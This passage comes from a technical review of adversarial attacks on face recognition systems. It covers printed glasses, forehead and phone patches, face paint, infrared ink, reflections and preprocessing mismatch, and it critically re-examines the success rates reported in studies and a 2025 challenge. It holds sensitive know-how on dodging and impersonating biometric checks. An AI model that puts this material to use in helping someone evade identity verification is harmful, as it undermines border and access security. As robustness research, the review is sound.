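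where rᵢ,ⱼ is the value in row i and column j. A pattern in a single colour scores zero and a fine checkerboard scores high. Cameras tend to lose sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, so a smoother pattern changes less on its way into the system.

The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For a pixel of colour q, the score is the product of the distances |q − p| over all colours p in a set of printable colours, so it is zero if q matches any of them. The weights κ₁ and κ₂ determine how much success against the network the attacker gives up for smoothness and printable colours.

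Each researcher then wore a separate pair of glasses for each attack and posed for 30 to 50 photographs. They stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. The table gives the percentage of photographs on which the attack succeeded. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network gave the victim a probability above a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90, as a cautious operator might require.

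| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | First author | 80 | 16 | 0 |
| | Second author | 97 | 88 | 75 |
| | Third author | 100 | 88 | 48 |
| 143 people | First author | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| | Second author | 100 | 16 | 0 |
| | Third author | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Impersonation succeeded on an average of 68% of photographs, compared with 100% in simulation on the same two networks. The average depends heavily on which victims the researchers happened to draw, because each of the six pairings worked either most of the time or rarely.

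The first author reached 80% only with larger frames that covered 10% of the image. With the standard frames, he did not fool the ten-person network in any photograph, even though simulated frames of that size had worked for all ten people it was trained to recognize. He was the only one of the ten who wore glasses in the training photographs, so the researchers suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

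### A printed patch and a phone screen

Sharif and colleagues needed the network's gradients to design their glasses, but Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues used only similarity scores in *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. Their program repeatedly altered a grey forehead patch and kept the version that most reduced ArcFace's scores for two photographs of the same person. This took between 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

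They first simulated the patch on LFW photographs, then filmed ten people wearing it as they walked towards a camera, in 60-second videos indoors and outdoors. The table gives dodging success in percent.

| Network | Rectangle with no design, simulated | Another person's forehead, simulated | Designed patch, simulated | Designed patch, on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 2 | 6 | 81 | 63–66 |
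| FaceNet | 16 | 68 | 86 | 92–96 |

The simulated and on-camera tests define success differently. In simulation, the attack succeeds if the similarity of a pair falls below the threshold. On camera, it succeeds in a frame if some stranger in the LFW database resembles the wearer more than the wearer's own ten reference photographs do, which depends on how many strangers the database contains. So although the attack seems weaker on camera against ArcFace and stronger against FaceNet, neither difference measures the effect of the camera alone.

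The FaceNet result is also less impressive because, in the simulated controls, covering the forehead with somebody else's skin was enough to dodge FaceNet on 68% of pairs. Kaznacheev and colleagues report no camera test with a plain patch or a bare forehead, so it is unclear how much the design contributed to the 92% to 96% result.

Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Reality*, attacked a commercial face recognition camera without any knowledge of its network. They computed dodging patches on three public models (ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace) and displayed them on a phone, which five volunteers held near their mouths. Their method, DiPA, succeeded in 48% of attempts, or 56% with a total variation penalty. Three earlier attacks shown on the same phone succeeded in 24% to 28%.

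For each method, the researchers made 25 patches, five per volunteer, and tried each one five times. All the reported success rates are multiples of 4%, which suggests that each patch was counted as a single success or failure. If so, the difference between 56% and 48% is two patches, and DiPA's lead over the best earlier attack is five patches, or seven with the penalty. That lead is probably real, but uncertain.

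Leonenkova and colleagues argue that patches shown on a screen need a smoothness penalty less than printed ones do, and that dropping it gives the attacker more freedom. In their tests, however, the smoothed patches did slightly better on the camera and reduced similarity further on the two other systems tested, Face++ and MobileFaceNet.

When a tester has no access to the real target, the choice of stand-in can change how the attacks rank. On Face++, the five attacks ranked in nearly the same order as on the camera. On MobileFaceNet, the mask pattern of Zolfi and colleagues ranked last, although on the camera it was the best of the three earlier attacks.

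### Face paint on twenty people

The largest of the recent tests used face paint. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) looked for a single pattern that would prevent recognition on any face. They let the attacker choose the colours, width and angle, but considered only stripes and chevrons, which are simple enough to paint by hand. They computed each pattern with full access to one network and tested it on ten.

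Testing had three stages. The first laid the pattern over LFW photographs as a half-transparent layer. In the second, ChatGPT's image generator redrew 92 photographs of 32 people with the pattern painted on. In the third, 20 volunteers had their faces painted and posed for photographs in five positions and at two distances. Including the unpainted and randomly painted versions, this produced 1,120 photographs.

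The best pattern reduced average accuracy to 29% with the simple overlay and 26% in the generated images, but only to 80% on real faces. The networks recognised 99.5% of the volunteers' pairs without paint and about 95% with a random pattern. The generated images look much more realistic than the overlays, but accuracy on them was no closer to the 80% measured on real faces.

The table compares the networks' accuracy, in percent, on this pattern. TransFace is the network on which the researchers computed it.

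| Network | Generated images | Real paint |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | 3.5 | 55.3 |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic SFace images | 4.1 | 68.0 |
| IResNet100 | 11.7 | 95.0 |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | 16.2 | 48.7 |
| IResNet18 | 16.8 | 97.2 |
| IResNet50 | 31.0 | 80.1 |
| IResNet50, trained on synthetic IDiff-Face images | 36.5 | 78.7 |
| EdgeFace | 44.2 | 94.4 |
| SwinFace | 48.7 | 94.1 |
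| TransFace | 49.7 | 90.7 |

Borsukiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation exaggerates the attack, but write that it generally preserves the order of patterns and networks. The three painted patterns did keep their order, but the networks mostly did not, with a correlation of only about 0.38 between their ranks on generated images and on real paint. IResNet18 was among the five weakest networks on generated images and the strongest on real paint.

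Some of the gap comes from the volunteers' photographs rather than the paint. The researchers photographed each volunteer on a single day, in consistent light and at high quality, so two pictures of the same volunteer were much more alike than two LFW pictures of the same celebrity. They also set new thresholds for these photographs. The paint lowered the similarity scores, but on most networks it rarely pushed them below the threshold. Adding the simulated pattern to the volunteers' unpainted photographs would show how much of the gap comes from the simulation.

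### Cameras that see in near-infrared

Several of the painted volunteers said that Face ID would no longer unlock their phones. This evidence is anecdotal, and it is puzzling because makeup that is obvious to a person may hardly show in the near-infrared light that Face ID uses. Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Systems that use it illuminate the face themselves, so they work in the dark, and their images have one channel of brightness instead of three of colour.

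In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif (2023) repeated the glasses experiment on six near-infrared networks. Each network had to match an infrared photograph to the right person in a gallery of ordinary photographs. Three people wore the glasses, and the researchers judged each attack on ten photographs. One network had the DOA defence, which had partly protected VGGFace against glasses in FACESEC. The table gives success rates in percent.

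| Attack | Simulated | Worn |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging, full access, average of six networks | 100 | 98 |
| Impersonation, full access, average of six networks | 86 | 78 |
| Dodging the network with DOA, full access | 100 | 97 |
| Impersonation on the network with DOA, full access | 53 | 37 |
| Dodging by transfer between three related networks | 88 | 44 |

Attacks made with full access to the network lost little of their success when people wore the glasses, but attacks transferred from another network lost half. This is probably because an attacker with full access can push the image well past the point where the network changes its answer. A transferred attack often gets only just past that point, so a small printing error or head movement can undo it.

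Worn impersonation succeeded more often than simulated impersonation on three of the six networks. But each worn success rate covers only three wearer-victim pairs. Twelve of the eighteen pairs succeeded in all ten photographs, so replacing one victim could change a network's rate by a third.

In *Human-Imperceptible Physical Adversarial Attack for NIR Face Recognition Models*, Xie, Wen and colleagues (2025) used ink that absorbs infrared light but is almost invisible to people. Their attacker could see only the identities and probabilities that the system returned. In a 35-second video with changing head positions, the ink prevented recognition in 82% of frames, averaged over four networks, compared with 64% for Cohen and Sharif's glasses and 46% for ink applied at random.

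Xie and colleagues also designed ink patches with a cruder simulation, which treated inked skin as completely black instead of modelling how it reflects infrared light. On camera, these patches succeeded in only 45% of frames, no better than random ink. A tester who designed a physical attack with the cruder simulation would have greatly underestimated the danger.

### When simulated robustness is a lower bound

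In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues treated robustness to simulated accessories as a lower bound on robustness to real ones. Sharif and colleagues had similarly reasoned in 2016 that an attacker who can't fool a system by editing pixels will also struggle to fool it in person.

The argument can be made exact. Let A be the set of images that the simulation allows the attacker to submit, and let B be the set of images that a real attacker could make the camera produce. If A contains everything in B, then

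best success rate over A ≥ best success rate over B.

Robustness is one minus the attack's success rate, so robustness to the best simulated attack can't be higher than robustness to the best real one. This assumes that both tests use the same people, task and threshold.

The inequality applies to the best attack in each set, but testers know only the best attack they found, which can be much weaker. In simulated tests by Kaznacheev and colleagues, allowing colour in the forehead patch lowered success against ArcFace from 81% to 70% and against FaceNet from 86% to 58%. Success fell because good patches were harder to find in the larger set, even though the best colour patch must be at least as good as the best grey one, since every grey patch is also a permitted colour patch.

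FACESEC's search for shared designs also fell short of the best attack, so its results for twenty people can't provide a lower bound either.

The argument also does not cover attackers without access to the target. They can only optimize their attack on a surrogate, and with fewer constraints they may produce a pattern that fits the surrogate too closely to work on other models. Adding real-world constraints can therefore improve the attack. The smoothed phone patches may be an example, although their advantage was small.

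The bound is most convincing for a full-access attack with one shape of frame against an ordinary camera. FACESEC allows any colour at any point on the frame, including every colour a printer can produce, and its search succeeds on nearly every face. But even in this case, a real attacker can choose a bigger frame than the one simulated, as the first author did in 2016.

A correct bound may also be too loose to help an operator. If simulated glasses succeed in every attempt, the lower bound on robustness is 0%, which holds whatever the result of a camera test. For the face paint, the networks' average accuracy was 26% on the generated images and 80% on real faces. A bound would be more useful for a system that resists most simulated attacks, because it would then guarantee some protection, provided the simulation leaves nothing out.

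### Shape, light and the camera itself

FACESEC's simulation recolours a fixed area of a flat image, but a solid object worn on the face can also change the face's outline and cast shadows on the skin around it. Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe an earlier method, AT3D, that produces textured three-dimensional shapes to wear on the face. They say it can evade both recognition and checks for fake faces.

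Light can alter the whole face by much more than the 8 levels that FACESEC allows for noise. *Invisible Mask* (2018) used infrared light, which bystanders can't see, and reported that attackers could find a workable light pattern in over 70% of cases. In *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024), coloured light fooled recognition in about 75% to 95% of phone photographs taken from less than 60 centimetres away. Those photographs were of faces printed on paper, so the tests didn't include real skin or head movement.

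Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, used a sheet of glass to reflect a second face into the camera's view. The camera receives a mixture of the two faces,

image = (1 − R) · person + R · reflected face,

where R is the share of light that the glass reflects. No simulation of glasses, stickers or masks includes such a mixture.

At a false match rate of 1%, the share of frames that networks accepted as somebody else ranged from 0.04% for MagFace to 13.7% for ArcFace. Almost all of the frames ArcFace accepted matched a third person who was not in the picture, and none matched the reflected person, so they were not successful impersonations. On buffalo_l, a newer model, the rate was 7.3%, and every accepted frame matched the reflected person.

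The experiment used a photograph on a laptop screen instead of a live person, which weakens the researchers' further claim that the attack evades detectors of fake faces. Their three detectors accepted 90% to 95% of frames that showed the photograph with no reflection. Holding up a photograph on a screen is a common way to cheat, so the detectors were already failing before the attack began.

An attacker can also interfere with the camera instead of altering the face. Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition*, used radio signals to put faint coloured lines across a phone's pictures of 50 faces, again shown on a laptop. At a false match rate of 0.1%, two networks still matched every genuine pair. The share of genuine pairs rejected rose from 0% to 22% for VeriLook, a commercial system, and from under 1% to 100% for DINOv3, a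 general-purpose vision model.

Each of these pairs was two frames from the same video, so the test compared distorted frames with each other. A phone or border gate would compare a distorted picture with a clean one stored earlier. The rejection rates could be quite different in that case, including for the two networks that seemed immune.

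## When the attacker does not know the face detector

Face recognition systems detect, crop and resize faces in different ways, and an outsider usually can't tell how a given system does it. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less effective an attack is when the attacker guesses wrong. The attacker in this study has full access to the recognition network but doesn't know the preprocessing steps before it.

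They took 3,000 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of high-resolution celebrity photographs, with ten portraits for each of 300 people. The network was always the ArcFace model from RobFR's software library. The scenario is a person who alters their own photographs before posting them, so that a system can't match them to a new picture. Croft and colleagues ran three dodging attacks:

- **MIM** is the momentum attack that RobFR also used, with a budget of 8 levels.
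- **LowKey** also computes the gradient on a blurred copy of the image, and it penalises changes that people would notice. Its budget is 8.
- **TIP-IM** moves the embedding away from the person and towards other people, and it randomly rotates and distorts the image during the calculation. Its budget is 12.

The attacker and the system each used one of seven face detectors, which gives 49 combinations for each attack. Croft and colleagues left out some detectors whose crops were very similar to those of others, so two detectors picked at random from real systems may differ less than these do. They set each system's threshold at a false match rate of 5%, fifty times the rate in FACESEC, and this higher rate makes dodging harder.

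### Matched and mismatched detectors

The table gives LowKey's success rates in percent. Each row is the detector the attacker used to compute the images, and each column is the detector in the system under attack.

| Attacker's detector | MTCNN | OpenCV | Dlib | MediaPipe | YOLOv8 | Centerface | RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 100 | 66 | 96 | 95 | 98 | 94 | 99 |
| OpenCV | 94 | 100 | 97 | 95 | 90 | 92 | 92 |
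| Dlib | 53 | 23 | 100 | 96 | 47 | 83 | 48 |
| MediaPipe | 57 | 22 | 99 | 100 | 53 | 85 | 54 |
| YOLOv8 | 100 | 67 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Centerface | 58 | 22 | 80 | 84 | 51 | 100 | 53 |
| RetinaFace | 100 | 64 | 95 | 96 | 100 | 93 | 100 |

LowKey always succeeded when the detectors matched. In the worst mismatches, where the attacker used MediaPipe or Centerface and the system used OpenCV, it succeeded only 22% of the time. Its average over all 42 mismatches was 78%, compared with 82% for MIM and 89% for TIP-IM. TIP-IM may do better because of its random distortions or its larger budget.

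The table's rows show the detector used to compute the attack, and its columns show the detector used by the target system. The table is far from symmetric. Attacks computed with OpenCV succeeded at least 90% of the time against every system, while systems that used OpenCV were the hardest to fool. A reader who swapped the axes would therefore conclude that OpenCV is a bad choice for an attacker, when it is the safest one. Croft and colleagues' text confirms which axis is which, because it describes a LowKey attack computed with MTCNN and tested on a Dlib system, and the figures it quotes appear in MTCNN's row.

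Differences in crop size may explain part of the asymmetry. These attacks can change only the pixels inside the attacker's crop, because the gradient is zero everywhere else. If the system's crop is larger, its outer part will be unaltered. This would explain OpenCV's results if it draws larger boxes than Dlib, MediaPipe and Centerface, but Croft and colleagues don't report the sizes.

The thresholds also affect the comparison between columns. Images computed with Centerface had an average cosine similarity to other photographs of the same person of 0.41 in the Dlib system and 0.36 in the OpenCV system. Despite the higher similarity in the Dlib system, they dodged it 80% of the time, compared with only 22% for OpenCV. This is probably because the Dlib system needed a much higher threshold to keep its false match rate at 5%. Such a threshold might also reject many unaltered photographs, which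 would inflate the success rates, but Croft and colleagues do not report how many were rejected.

### Why a different crop weakens the attack

A different box changes where each part of the face falls in the crop and how large it appears. Suppose the attacker's detector draws a box 560 pixels wide, which the software shrinks to 112 by averaging. Each pixel in the crop covers 5 pixels across in the photograph. Suppose also that the attack produces vertical stripes that raise one column of crop pixels by 8 levels, lower the next by 8, and so on. In the photograph, each stripe is 5 pixels wide.

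Now let the system's detector draw a box 448 pixels wide, so that each crop pixel covers only 4 pixels of the photograph. If the box starts at the edge of a stripe, the first five crop pixels change by

+8, −4, 0, +4, −8

instead of +8, −8, +8, −8, +8. The average size of the change has fallen from 8 to 4.8, and some of the signs are wrong. A shift can do even more damage than a change of scale. If the system's box is also 560 pixels wide but starts 2.5 pixels further to the right, each crop pixel covers equal parts of a raised and a lowered stripe, and the whole pattern averages to zero.

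Real perturbations are less regular than this, but Parlayıcı and colleagues found the same effect in them. When they moved a momentum attack from whole photographs to aligned crops, restricting the perturbation to the crop lowered the success rate by 4.7 percentage points, and changing the sampling lowered it by 26.6. When they limited the same attack to smoother patterns, the loss from a half-pixel shift fell from 30 points to about 1. This suggests that a different crop might affect the broad patches of colour on adversarial glasses or masks less than it affects faint noise, but Croft and colleagues tested only digital noise.

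The overlap between two crops is a poor predictor of how well an attack will transfer between them. Croft and colleagues measured overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Attacks computed with Centerface tended to lose more strength when the crops overlapped less, but overlap explained only 15% of the variation. They also found that ArcFace relied on different parts of the face when the crop changed, so even an intact perturbation might alter features that no longer mattered much.

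### Resizing methods

Croft and colleagues also kept the detector fixed and varied the resizing method. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies one pixel from each small area of the photograph, while bilinear, bicubic and area resizing combine several. The choice made little difference. For example, the average similarity of LowKey images computed with area resizing to the original photograph was between −0.48 and −0.59, whichever method the system used.

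Croft and colleagues don't discuss one large exception. When the attacker computed MIM with nearest-neighbour resizing, the attack had almost no effect on systems that used any of the other three methods, where the altered photographs kept a similarity of 0.99 to the originals. This may be because the gradient reaches only the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing copies, and the other methods then average those few changed pixels with many unchanged ones. LowKey's blur and TIP-IM's distortions would spread the changes more widely. But MIM also failed against a system that used nearest-neighbour resizing itself, with a similarity of 0.87. Averaging can't explain that, so the run may have been faulty.

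### How the attack disturbs its own crop

In the main tests, the system reused the box that its detector had drawn on the unaltered photograph. A real system would run the detector on the altered photograph. Croft and colleagues tested this with both the attacker and the system using MTCNN, so the attacker knew everything about the system. The attack did not target the detector, but the noise still moved the box slightly, and the old and new boxes overlapped by 93% to 94%.

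That small movement weakened two of the attacks considerably. The average similarity between the altered and original photographs rose from −0.58 to −0.30 for LowKey and from −0.16 to 0.00 for MIM, but hardly changed for TIP-IM. The system would probably still fail to match most of these photographs, because photographs of two strangers typically have a similarity near zero.

Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the detector's errors helped their attacker by 2 to 4 points. They attribute the difference to where each attack computes its noise. Noise fitted to one exact crop works less well when the crop moves. Noise computed on the whole photograph isn't tied to that crop, and a badly placed crop makes recognition harder.

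### Averaging over several kinds of preprocessing

To make the attacks less dependent on one detector, Croft and colleagues averaged the attacker's objective over several versions of the preprocessing:

L_avg(x′) = (1/N) · Σᵢ L(x′, Aᵢ).

Here x′ is the altered photograph, L is the original objective, and each Aᵢ is one of N = 9 ways of preparing the photograph. Five crop the face with different detectors, picked at random, and four resize the image by a random factor between 0.5 and 2 with a random method. Noise that works in only one crop contributes little to the average, so the attack favours noise that works in many.

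The abstract reports an improvement of up to 27%, but the largest rise in success in the results is 24 points, from 66% to 90%, for LowKey images computed with MTCNN and tested against the OpenCV system. Against the same system, MIM rose from 69% to 89% and TIP-IM from 84% to 90%. There was little room to improve against the other detectors, because the attacks computed with MTCNN already succeeded at least 94% of the time. The averaging made LowKey weaker when the detectors matched, raising the similarity from −0.58 to −0.17, but LowKey still succeeded every time.

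This test is easier than an attack on an unknown system. The attacker picked detectors from the same software library that supplied the targets, so the target's detector was often among them. To show that the method works against an unfamiliar detector, Croft and colleagues would have needed to exclude the target's detector from the attacker's set.

Parlayıcı and colleagues came closer to such a test with their alignment-aware attack. It kept 72% to 78% of its gain on systems that only cropped to the detector's box, a method the attack had never used. In a separate comparison, random rescaling alone, which requires no knowledge of the alignment, achieved about half of the improvement.

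Another figure raises doubts about the size of the noise in Croft and colleagues' tests. They report that the altered images had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 12.5 decibels, with and without the averaging. This ratio falls as the changes grow, and changes of at most 12 levels can't push it below about 26.5. A ratio of 12.5 would mean a typical change of about 60 levels per pixel value, which anyone would notice. Either this figure or the stated budgets must be wrong. If the noise was that strong, a mismatch would probably weaken attacks that kept to a budget of 8 more than the table suggests.

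### Systems that align the face

Croft and colleagues used photographs that were already aligned, and their systems didn't align them again. Many real systems do align their input, which could make the choice of detector less important, because the final crop then depends on where the detector finds the facial landmarks and not on the box it draws.

Parlayıcı and colleagues argue that alignment largely removes the differences between detectors. In their test, an ordinary momentum attack succeeded about 24% of the time when the system used MTCNN and 25% when it used RetinaFace. But comparing these two detectors is a weak test of the argument, because attacks can transfer between them without any alignment. In Croft and colleagues' study, LowKey images computed with either detector dodged recognition at least 99% of the time when the system used the other, and no alignment was applied. A test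 with Centerface and OpenCV would show more clearly how much alignment helps.

### Preprocessing as part of the attacker's knowledge

RobFR defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the network's architecture, parameters and gradients. Croft and colleagues' attacker meets that definition in all 49 combinations, yet LowKey's success ranges from 22% to 100%. The same attacker would also have full knowledge in FACESEC, where knowledge K consists of the training set D and the architecture h. Neither scheme includes knowledge of the preprocessing. Adding the preprocessing as A would distinguish the attacker on the table's diagonal, who has K = {D, h, A}, from the attacker in the cell with the lowest success, who has only K = {D, h}.

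A test on already cropped faces implicitly gives A to the attacker. All the tests by Yang and colleagues do this, including the black-box ones. Tong and colleagues also aligned their open-set photographs with MTCNN first, so even their "zero knowledge" attacker could work on the image in the form the network would receive. Their black-box results therefore apply to an attacker who knows the preprocessing but not the network.

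An attacker who has access to neither the face detector nor the recognition network can succeed much less often. Croft and colleagues left this combination to future work, but Parlayıcı and colleagues tested a version of it on three newer networks that the attacker had not used. A momentum attack computed on whole photographs succeeded 41% of the time when these networks also received whole photographs, and 2% of the time when the system aligned and cropped the face first.

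The same problem can change which attack looks strongest. Parlayıcı and colleagues examined how thirteen methods for protecting photographs from face recognition had been tested, and found that only TIP-IM's test detected and aligned the face. Most of the others shrank the whole photograph or cropped it to the detector's box. TIP-IM computes its noise on an aligned crop, so tests on whole photographs put it at a disadvantage. In such a test it succeeded 18% of the time, which placed it last among four attacks and far behind the others. When the system aligned the face, its success rate rose to 43%, within the range of the other three.

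An operator can't rely on keeping the preprocessing secret. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) found that query attacks on general image classifiers were up to seven times less effective when they ignored the preprocessing, but that an attacker could often identify it with a few hundred queries. Some attacks succeed without identifying it. Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) computed the noise for *LowKey* on four networks at once, with detection and alignment included, and tested it on Amazon's face recognition service. The service listed the right person among its fifty best matches for 95.4% of new photographs, but for only 2.4% after LowKey had altered that person's stored photographs.

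## Two tests from 2025 built on ready-made attack images

Computing new attacks for every system takes time and skill, and the strongest methods also need access to the network. A tester can avoid this by computing a set of attack images once and running every system on them. Two tests from 2025 work this way. One was a competition between research teams, and the other, RobFace, is a test suite with images selected so that its scores would follow those of full attacks.

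### The IJCB challenge

The competition took place at IJCB 2025, a biometrics conference. Its organisers, who included the Portuguese company Youverse and researchers at the University of Coimbra, set two tasks. In the detection track, a program had to tell attacked photographs from clean ones. In the resilience track, it had to match faces correctly despite the attacks.

In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) call the threat model black-box. More exactly, it is a transfer attack in which the attacker has a public ArcFace model as the only surrogate and can alter each photograph separately. The paper doesn't give the perturbation budgets, so its success rates can't be compared with those for RobFR's budget of 8.

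Entrants received clean photographs from CelebA and LFW, and versions altered by ten attacks. Five attacks apply the fast gradient sign method repeatedly: the basic iterative method, its momentum version, and variants that resize the image at random, smooth the gradient, or concentrate the noise in patches (PI-FGSM). Carlini and Wagner's attack, L-BFGS and DeepFool search for the smallest change that fools the model. JSMA alters only the most influential pixels, and an evolutionary attack uses trial and error instead of gradients.

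The hidden test used four attacks:

- **Grid occlusion** draws black lines across the photograph.
- **Most significant bit (MSB)** corrupts the leading binary digits of pixel values.
- **SI-FGSM** computes the gradient over several scaled copies of the image.
- **PI-FGSM** was already among the ten training attacks.

Tremoço and colleagues describe all four as unseen in one passage and mention three unseen attacks in another. Three is the correct number.

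The hidden test had 11,000 genuine pairs and 100,000 pairs of different people, in good-quality photographs like those on visa applications. The organisers made 44,000 dodging attacks with all four methods. They made 220,000 impersonation attacks with only SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, because the other two methods, grid lines and corrupted bits, damage a face without making it resemble anyone in particular.

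### Detecting attacked photographs

The organisers ranked the detectors on four measures and added up the ranks. The first two were the share of attacks missed and the share of clean photographs flagged. The third, the F1 score, combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. The fourth, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), is the probability that the detector gives a higher attack score to a random attacked photograph than to a random clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows every measure except the F1 score.

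| Entry | Attacks missed (%) | Clean photographs flagged (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab, first entry | 0.19 | 3.47 | 0.9995 |
| BioLab, second entry | 0.16 | 16.98 | 0.9992 |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49 | 15.21 | 0.9967 |
| Team-Roma | 8.73 | 0.43 | 0.9888 |
| SaeidUCC | 100 | 0 | 0.4661 |

BioLab's winning detector was a small network that learned to recognise each of the ten training attacks separately, then added up its ten scores to decide whether a photograph was clean. At its chosen setting, it would flag about 347 of every 10,000 honest travellers at a border gate, compared with 43 for Team-Roma's detector. If attacks are rare, nearly all of either detector's alarms would be false.

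Team-Roma's AUC fell to 0.773 on grid occlusion, though its overall figure barely reflects this. When every attack is compared with the same clean photographs, the overall AUC is an average of the AUCs for the separate attacks, weighted by each attack's share w of the attacked photographs. No AUC can exceed 1, so grid occlusion's contribution to the shortfall can't exceed the whole shortfall:

w · (1 − 0.773) ≤ 1 − 0.9888, which gives w ≤ 0.05.

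Grid images therefore made up at most about 5% of the attacked photographs. If the dodging attacks were split evenly, the published counts give 11,000 grid images among 264,000 attacks, or about 4%. The high overall AUCs mostly measure detection of gradient-based noise.

Tremoço and colleagues attribute Team-Roma's high rate of missed attacks to grid occlusion. By the same calculation, even if the detector had missed every grid image, those images would account for at most 5 of the 8.73 percentage points, so it must have missed many other attacks too.

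### Recognising people despite an attack

The organisers ranked the recognition systems by a robustness score,

score = (1 − EER) × (1 − ASR).

ASR is the attack success rate. EER, the equal error rate, is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly rejects genuine pairs as often as it wrongly accepts strangers. Here the EER calculation includes the attacked photographs.

Under grid occlusion, Team-Roma's system had an EER of 24.17% and an attack success rate of 71.09%, which gave it a score of 0.7583 × 0.2891 = 0.219. The two error rates differ because the EER is calculated with a threshold that can be adjusted after the attack. With a looser threshold, the system would match about three quarters of the attacked genuine pairs, but it would also accept about a quarter of strangers.

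A system that assigned similarity scores at random would have an EER of 50% and an attack success rate of 50%, so its robustness score would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Team-Roma's system scored lower than that under grid occlusion. The table gives the attack success rate in percent, followed by the robustness score. It leaves out Gradient Ascent's second entry, which performed much like its first.

| Attack | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent, first entry | SaeidUCC |
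|---|---|---|---|
| No attack (EER only) | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.2 |
| Grid occlusion, dodging | 71.1 / 0.22 | 73.2 / 0.19 | 53.8 / 0.26 |
| MSB, dodging | 81.8 / 0.14 | 99.95 / 0.00 | 95.0 / 0.02 |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6 / 0.52 | 27.6 / 0.60 | 41.2 / 0.35 |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0 / 0.80 | 20.8 / 0.67 | 41.3 / 0.35 |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8 / 0.74 | 13.9 / 0.75 | 46.8 / 0.31 |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1 / 0.90 | 10.9 / 0.78 | 47.1 / 0.31 |
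| Overall score | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.24 |

SaeidUCC's system, which used adversarial training, had the best score under grid occlusion only because it was close to guessing throughout. Its EER was 39% even without an attack, so its result is weak evidence about adversarial training. Tremoço and colleagues nevertheless take the result as a sign that this defence depends heavily on how developers implement it.

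Team-Roma won with a FaceNet model and a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood before the network receives the photograph. Tremoço and colleagues credit the blur with much of the success, but without results for the same network with no blur, it's hard to tell how much the blur contributed. The network was already much more accurate than its rivals on clean photographs. It had also benefited from earlier training on CASIA-WebFace, although the paper's abstract says all models were trained only on the data provided.

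The choice of surrogate may also have helped. Yang and colleagues found that attacks transferred poorly between FaceNet and the other networks in RobFR, and every gradient-based attack in the challenge used ArcFace as the surrogate. The same images would probably have been a harder test for an ArcFace entry.

Even the winning system was weak by current standards. Its EER on clean photographs was 4.1%, while the ordinary networks in RobFR had error rates of 0.3% to 1.8%, though on different photographs. Biometric Update's *Youverse-run challenge shows biometrics vulnerable to certain low-tech attacks* (2025) reported that grid lines and corrupted bits consistently defeated biometric systems. Those systems were competition entries, so the result may not carry over to commercial products.

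### Are grid lines and flipped bits adversarial attacks?

Both methods come from *Unravelling Robustness of Deep Learning based Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (Goswami, Ratha and colleagues, 2018). The grid attack picks points along the top and left edges of the photograph and joins each to a point on the opposite edge with a black line one pixel wide. The bit attack picks pixels at random and flips one of the three leading binary digits. Flipping the first digit changes a value by 128, the second by 64 and the third by 32. For example, a pixel value of 200 (11001000 in binary) becomes 72 when the first digit flips. This change of 128 is sixteen times what a budget of 8 allows, though only some of the pixels change.

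Neither method uses a recognition network, not even a surrogate, but both can greatly reduce recognition accuracy. Goswami and colleagues distorted half the photographs in PaSC, a collection of casual snapshots, and set the false match rate at 1%. The share of genuine pairs that VGGFace accepted fell from 54.3% to 3.2% with grid lines and 1.3% with flipped bits. They report that simple distortions reduced VGGFace's accuracy about as much as two attacks computed with gradients. On MEDS, a second collection, the share fell less, from 78.4% to 50.3% with grid lines and 45.0% with flipped bits.

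Goswami and colleagues count any alteration that changes the system's answer as a successful adversarial attack. Carlini and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that someone designed the input specifically to cause an error. A grid drawn at random fits that definition only loosely, because the person drawing it intends to cause an error but the position of the lines doesn't depend on the system.

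Random distortions measure typical behaviour, so they can miss the worst case that a search is meant to find. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, but an attacker who searches for it might find it quickly. A high success rate for random grids reveals a real weakness, but a low one would not have shown that the system was safe from a carefully placed grid. An attacker who could search over the positions of the lines would do at least as well as the random grids did.

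Someone who uploads a photograph to an automated service could draw lines on it to prevent a match, but submitting a completely black image would also work. Success at dodging therefore means little unless the test also requires the photograph to look acceptable, and a human reviewer or a simple quality check would probably reject one covered in black lines. This makes the grid and bit results most useful as tests of damaged images and less useful for assessing attackers who need to go unnoticed.

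### Attacks that ignore the defence

The organisers did not adapt any of the attacks to the entrants' defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after a defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works, and treats attempting one as a necessary part of proposing any defence.

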